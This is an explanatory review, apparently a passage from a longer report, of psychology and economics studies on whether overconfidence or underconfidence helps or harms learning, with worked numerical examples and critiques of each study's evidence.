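Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, re-examined a 2007 finding that recall fell less among more overconfident children. They repeated the experiment with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern. But the more overconfident children had started with lower recall, and the two groups did equally well later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*. The researchers then simulated four sets of 1,000 children under different assumptions. Using the 2007 method,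 they found a benefit even in the set where overconfidence had no effect on learning.

Neither step shows whether confidence helps, so Hu and colleagues also changed it directly. They put headbands on 64 children and told them that the headbands measured their memory from their brain waves. They told a random half that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. The first group became more overconfident, but recall changed by about the same amount in both groups over the task. When Hu and colleagues ignored the random assignment and sorted the same children by the 2007 method, overconfidence again appeared to help.

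The replication and simulation are strong evidence that the 2007 comparison can't show that overconfidence helps. Of the three, only the headband experiment tests cause and effect, and it is weaker evidence that there is no benefit at all. With 32 children in each group, a difference would have to be about half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance. Also, the most plausible benefit of overconfidence is that it keeps people from giving up over months or years, and a child working through a few word lists can slacken but has little opportunity to quit. The truckers who forecast more miles than their record warranted were less likely to leave the job, but that is only a correlation, and staying was not necessarily good for them.

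### Competing for a prize

Another argument that overconfidence can help comes from evolutionary theory. In 2011 Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled two people who want the same prize. Each has a fixed strength, may be biased about it, and has only a rough idea of her rival's. She claims the prize if she thinks she is stronger. If only one person claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, the stronger one takes the prize, and both are harmed by the fight.

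Suppose a woman has a 40% chance of beating her rival for a prize worth 100 points. She will claim the prize if she is overconfident, but not if she judges their strengths accurately. If a fight takes 20 points from her, win or lose, she gains 40 − 20 = 20 points on average when her rival fights and 100 when he backs off, so overconfidence helps her either way. If a fight takes 60 points, she loses 20 on average each time he fights, and claiming the prize helps her on average only if he backs off more than one time in six. Johnson and Fowler concluded that overconfidence is beneficial when the prize is large enough relative to the losses from conflict.

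This result depends on the model's rule that people claim the prize only if they think they are stronger. Overconfidence helps them because that rule ignores the size of the prize and the cost. Someone who knew her chance of winning was 40%, and weighed it against the prize and the cost, would claim in the 20-point case without overestimating herself.

Strength is fixed in the model, so nobody in it learns. The model could apply to a violinist deciding whether to audition for an orchestra, but it gives no reason to think that overrating her playing will help her play better. Dawson and de Meza's argument that confidence signals ability is likewise about what people gain by impressing others.

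### Stopping too soon

People who study alone have to decide when they have done enough. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2013), in *Self-Regulated Learning*, review how students make that decision. Typically, a student works on one chapter until she thinks she will remember it, then moves on. Suppose she stops studying a list of 40 words when she is 90% sure of remembering each one. She expects to forget four, but if she really remembers only 60% of them, she will forget 16.

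In laboratory experiments, people who can drop items from study tend to do so as soon as they think they have learned them, although trying to recall them again would help. Karpicke (2009) found that learners who controlled their own practice dropped items after recalling them and later remembered them poorly. They were right that they could recall the items at that moment, but they assumed they would still be able to later, or did not realise that recalling something strengthens the memory of it. In a survey that Bjork and colleagues describe, about 70% of students said they tested themselves to find out how well they had learned something, and only 18% said they did so because they learned more that way. Some of the harm therefore comes from misunderstanding how memory works, which can happen even when a student is perfectly calibrated about today's answers.

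Dunlosky and Katherine Rawson linked the harm more directly to misjudged answers in experiments published in 2012. Their students learned definitions of technical terms, typed each one from memory and judged how much of it they had got right. They practised each definition until they had judged it correct three times, and took a final test two days later. In one experiment, Dunlosky and Rawson changed how accurately students could judge their answers, and in another they compared students who already differed in accuracy. In both, students who judged their answers more accurately remembered more. Kenney and Bailey (2021) interpret this as showing that overconfident students stop studying too early. Only the experiment that changed students' accuracy is evidence of cause and effect, and even there, whatever helped students judge their answers may also have helped them learn the definitions.

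Science News Explores' *Knowing what you don't know can help your grades improve* describes a chemistry course that showed students exactly what they didn't know and how to tackle it. The weakest students' grades rose by 10 percent. The course made students less sure of themselves and also gave them a better list of things to study, so either change may have raised their grades.

Misplaced confidence can also lead students to choose worse methods. In experiments by Nate Kornell, 90% of participants learned more when they spread their practice out than when they bunched it together, but afterwards 72% said bunching had worked better. Bjork and colleagues suggest this is because bunched study feels easier. If so, these students may have made the same error as the people who started with easy kanji, taking ease as a sign of skill.

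### Blaming the marker

A learner's mark often depends on something besides her skill, such as how strict the teacher is. Heidhues and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an overconfident person may then learn the wrong lesson from her results. If she won't revise her opinion of her own ability, she blames every disappointing mark on the teacher. She then decides that effort isn't worthwhile, works less and gets even lower marks.

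Suppose a student can get two questions right without studying and one more for each hour she studies, but believes she could get four right without studying. The teacher gives credit for only half of her correct answers, and she sees only her total score. She studies for four hours if she thinks the teacher credits half, and proportionally less if she thinks the teacher credits a smaller share. The table shows what happens if she starts out correctly believing that the teacher credits half.

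| Assignment | Hours studied | Answers right | Mark | Answers she thinks were right | Share she thinks the teacher credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 | 35.7% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 35.4% |

After that, her marks match her beliefs, so she has no reason to question her ability. She keeps studying for about 2.8 hours when four would be best.

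Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, tested this theory with 189 online participants, who answered five rounds of eight verbal reasoning questions. A computer gave credit for half of their correct answers. Participants knew that it rejected a fixed share but not its size, and saw only their marks. After each round, they bid for the chance to take a further test with honest marking, and the researchers used the bids to infer their beliefs about the marker. The researchers classed 149 participants as overconfident for overestimating, after the first round, how many answers they had got right.

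Overconfident people's time on the questions fell by 47 seconds a round, compared with 33 seconds for everyone else. Marray and colleagues treat the difference as a loss of effort, but the evidence is weak because the difference is only one and a half times its standard error. The overconfident people also seem to have taken longer at the start, so over all five rounds they spent at least as much time as the others.

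The evidence about beliefs is also mixed. Marray and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model that accounts for each person's previous belief, that learning lowered overconfident people's belief about the share credited by five percentage points over the experiment. But their average belief was about 31% after both the first and fifth rounds, when the truth was 50%. This resembles the student in the table, who goes wrong mainly at the first mark.

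Part of that early error may be an artefact like the one in the children's study. Bad luck in the first round lowered a person's mark, which made the marker look harsh, and also made that person more likely to count as overconfident. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two groups' beliefs was nearly as large in the fifth round, when first-round luck no longer mattered. Still, the researchers measured overconfidence rather than assigning it, so something else about these people could have caused the gap. The theory gives much less reason to worry when a learner can see which answers were wrong, because she can no longer blame the marker for all of them.

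### Staying with a failing choice

Early success can make people slow to abandon a choice that has stopped working. In *Confidence Freeze* (Zhang and He, 2026), 99 people first did ten practice rounds, which gave a reward 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. They then chose repeatedly between two options, one of which gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. These rates switched between the options four times. After the first switch, the group with the better start stayed with the option that had become worse for 3.2 rounds on average, compared with 1.8 for the other group.

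Staying for a round or two is reasonable, since even the better option fails three times in ten. In each extra round with the worse option, the chance of winning is 30% instead of 70%, so 1.4 extra rounds lose a little over half a win on average. That loss is small in this game, but it could be large for a student who keeps using a poor study method for a whole term.

Zhang and He also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 every three rounds. They looked for moments when confidence had fallen by at least two points and the person still didn't switch. These made up 38% of the cases they examined in the group with the better start and 12% in the other. So people who persisted were often not overconfident by then, but doubted their choice and carried on anyway, perhaps out of habit.

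Two changes seemed to help them switch sooner. In a second experiment, 110 people used a version that displayed the history of results, and those with the better start switched after 2.1 rounds. In a third, with 123 people, some got a prompt to pause and reflect on their strategy. Among those with the better start, people who got the prompt switched after 2.3 rounds and the rest after 3.4. The evidence for the prompt is stronger because the researchers compared people with and without it in the same experiment, whereas they compared the displayed history with results from their earlier one.

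All these results are tentative. The paper's abstract reports that people persisted through 6.2 losses on average, but the results section gives 3.2. That section also has "X.XX" in place of a statistic meant to show that early success raised confidence.

### Confidence in place of feedback

Someone learning without a teacher may use her own confidence to decide what to repeat. Guggenmos and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (2016), trained 29 people to judge the tilt of faint striped patterns and never told them whether they were right. The participants learned to judge fainter patterns, and some of the improvement remained ten weeks later. The researchers' explanation is that the brain treats unusually high confidence like a reward:

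learning signal = confidence in this answer − usual confidence

A positive signal strengthens the connections in the brain that produced the answer, and a negative one weakens them.

We can apply the formula to the three learners in the first section, who each got six out of ten right. Owen's average confidence was 74%, so his right answers, at 90%, would give a signal of +16, and his wrong ones, at 50%, a signal of −24. Practice would strengthen his right answers and weaken his wrong ones, even though he was overconfident by 14 points. Ruth was always 60% sure, so she would get no signal. Dina would get +30 for her wrong answers and −20 for her right ones, so the more she practised alone, the more firmly she would learn her mistakes.

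If the formula is right, being overconfident by the same amount about everything does not harm a learner, because the excess raises both terms and cancels out. Metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, is what matters for someone learning alone.

The evidence that people learn this way is correlational. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards, tracked the learning signal. People whose brain activity tracked it more strongly tended to learn more (a correlation of .40). Nobody changed people's confidence to see whether their learning changed.

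### How much feedback to use

Learners who get feedback still have to decide how seriously to take it. In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning* (2025), Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues had people learn which of two mouse buttons went with each of two pictures. After each answer, participants saw a smiling or displeased face, which they knew would be misleading a quarter of the time. Their accuracy levelled off about four trials before their confidence did. As they grew more confident, a misleading displeased face lowered their confidence less.

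A Bayesian would also become harder to sway as she grew more certain. If she is 80% sure that she has learned the right buttons and sees a displeased face, she should drop to 57%. If she is 95% sure, she should drop only to 86%. But people adjusted their beliefs less than this. Their learning curves fitted best if they treated the faces as right 60% of the time instead of 75%, which would mean that someone 80% sure dropped only to 73%. People also discounted the faces more as learning went on.

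In a third experiment, people could pay for feedback, and their confidence was a better predictor of whether they did so than their accuracy was. Overconfidence could do the most harm here. Suppose a learner has a 60% chance of having the buttons the right way round. If she bought one more face and followed it, she would be right 75% of the time. But if she is 90% sure she already has them right, no single face could change her mind, so she has no reason to pay for one and stays at 60%.

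Ben Yehuda and colleagues measured confidence but didn't manipulate it. They tried to separate the effect of confidence from that of skill by focusing on the trials after accuracy had levelled off, when accuracy rose by only about two more points while confidence kept climbing. This makes it more likely that confidence itself reduced the use of feedback, but doesn't prove it.

Confidence can also make people learn more from feedback, depending on what they are confident about. If a darts player misses the board but felt the dart slip, she learns little about her aim from the miss. If she is sure she threw it as she intended, her aim must have been wrong, and she should change it. In *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* (Frömer and colleagues, 2021), 40 people learned to press a button at a particular time after a tone. After each press,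 they predicted how early or late they had been, said how sure they were of the prediction, and then saw their actual error. People who were more confident when their predictions were more precise learned the timing faster, as did a simulated learner with the same ability.

The researchers call this ability confidence calibration, but it is closer to what this report calls metacognitive sensitivity. The link across the 40 people is also only a correlation. It may exist because people who pick up the timing quickly find it easier to tell when they have missed it.

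### The costs of underconfidence

The example of paying for feedback also works in reverse. Suppose a learner has a 90% chance of being right about the buttons but feels only 60% sure. She will pay for another face and switch if it looks displeased, which lowers her chance of being right to 75%. When feedback is unreliable, she loses as much from underconfidence as the other learner loses from overconfidence.

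An underconfident student could also misjudge her teacher. If her marks are higher than she expects and she won't revise her opinion of herself, she will think the marking is lenient. In Marray and colleagues' experiment, the 40 people who were not overconfident believed after the first round that the marker credited about 76% of correct answers. The overconfident people's estimate of 31% was closer to the truth. The 40 included people who had judged their scores accurately, and the researchers found no sign that learning changed the group's beliefs in the way the theory predicts.

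Studies conflict on whether good learners judge themselves accurately. Dimler's *Believing In Yourself* cites a 2017 study in which fourth graders with a realistic idea of their abilities did better at school than those who rated themselves too high or too low. But Hu et al. (2025), from the Beijing group behind the headband experiment, found that better learners judged their own learning less accurately and tended to be underconfident. The hard–easy effect could produce some of that underconfidence. Neither result shows that accurate judgement makes people learn better or worse.

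For a student deciding when to stop revising, underconfidence probably does less harm than overconfidence. If she goes over 40 words she already knows, she loses an evening, but recalling them again makes her more likely to remember them next month. If she stops too early, she doesn't find out what she has forgotten until the test. Underconfidence does more harm when it stops someone from enrolling on a course or sitting an exam, because she then gets neither the practice nor a result that could correct her opinion of herself.
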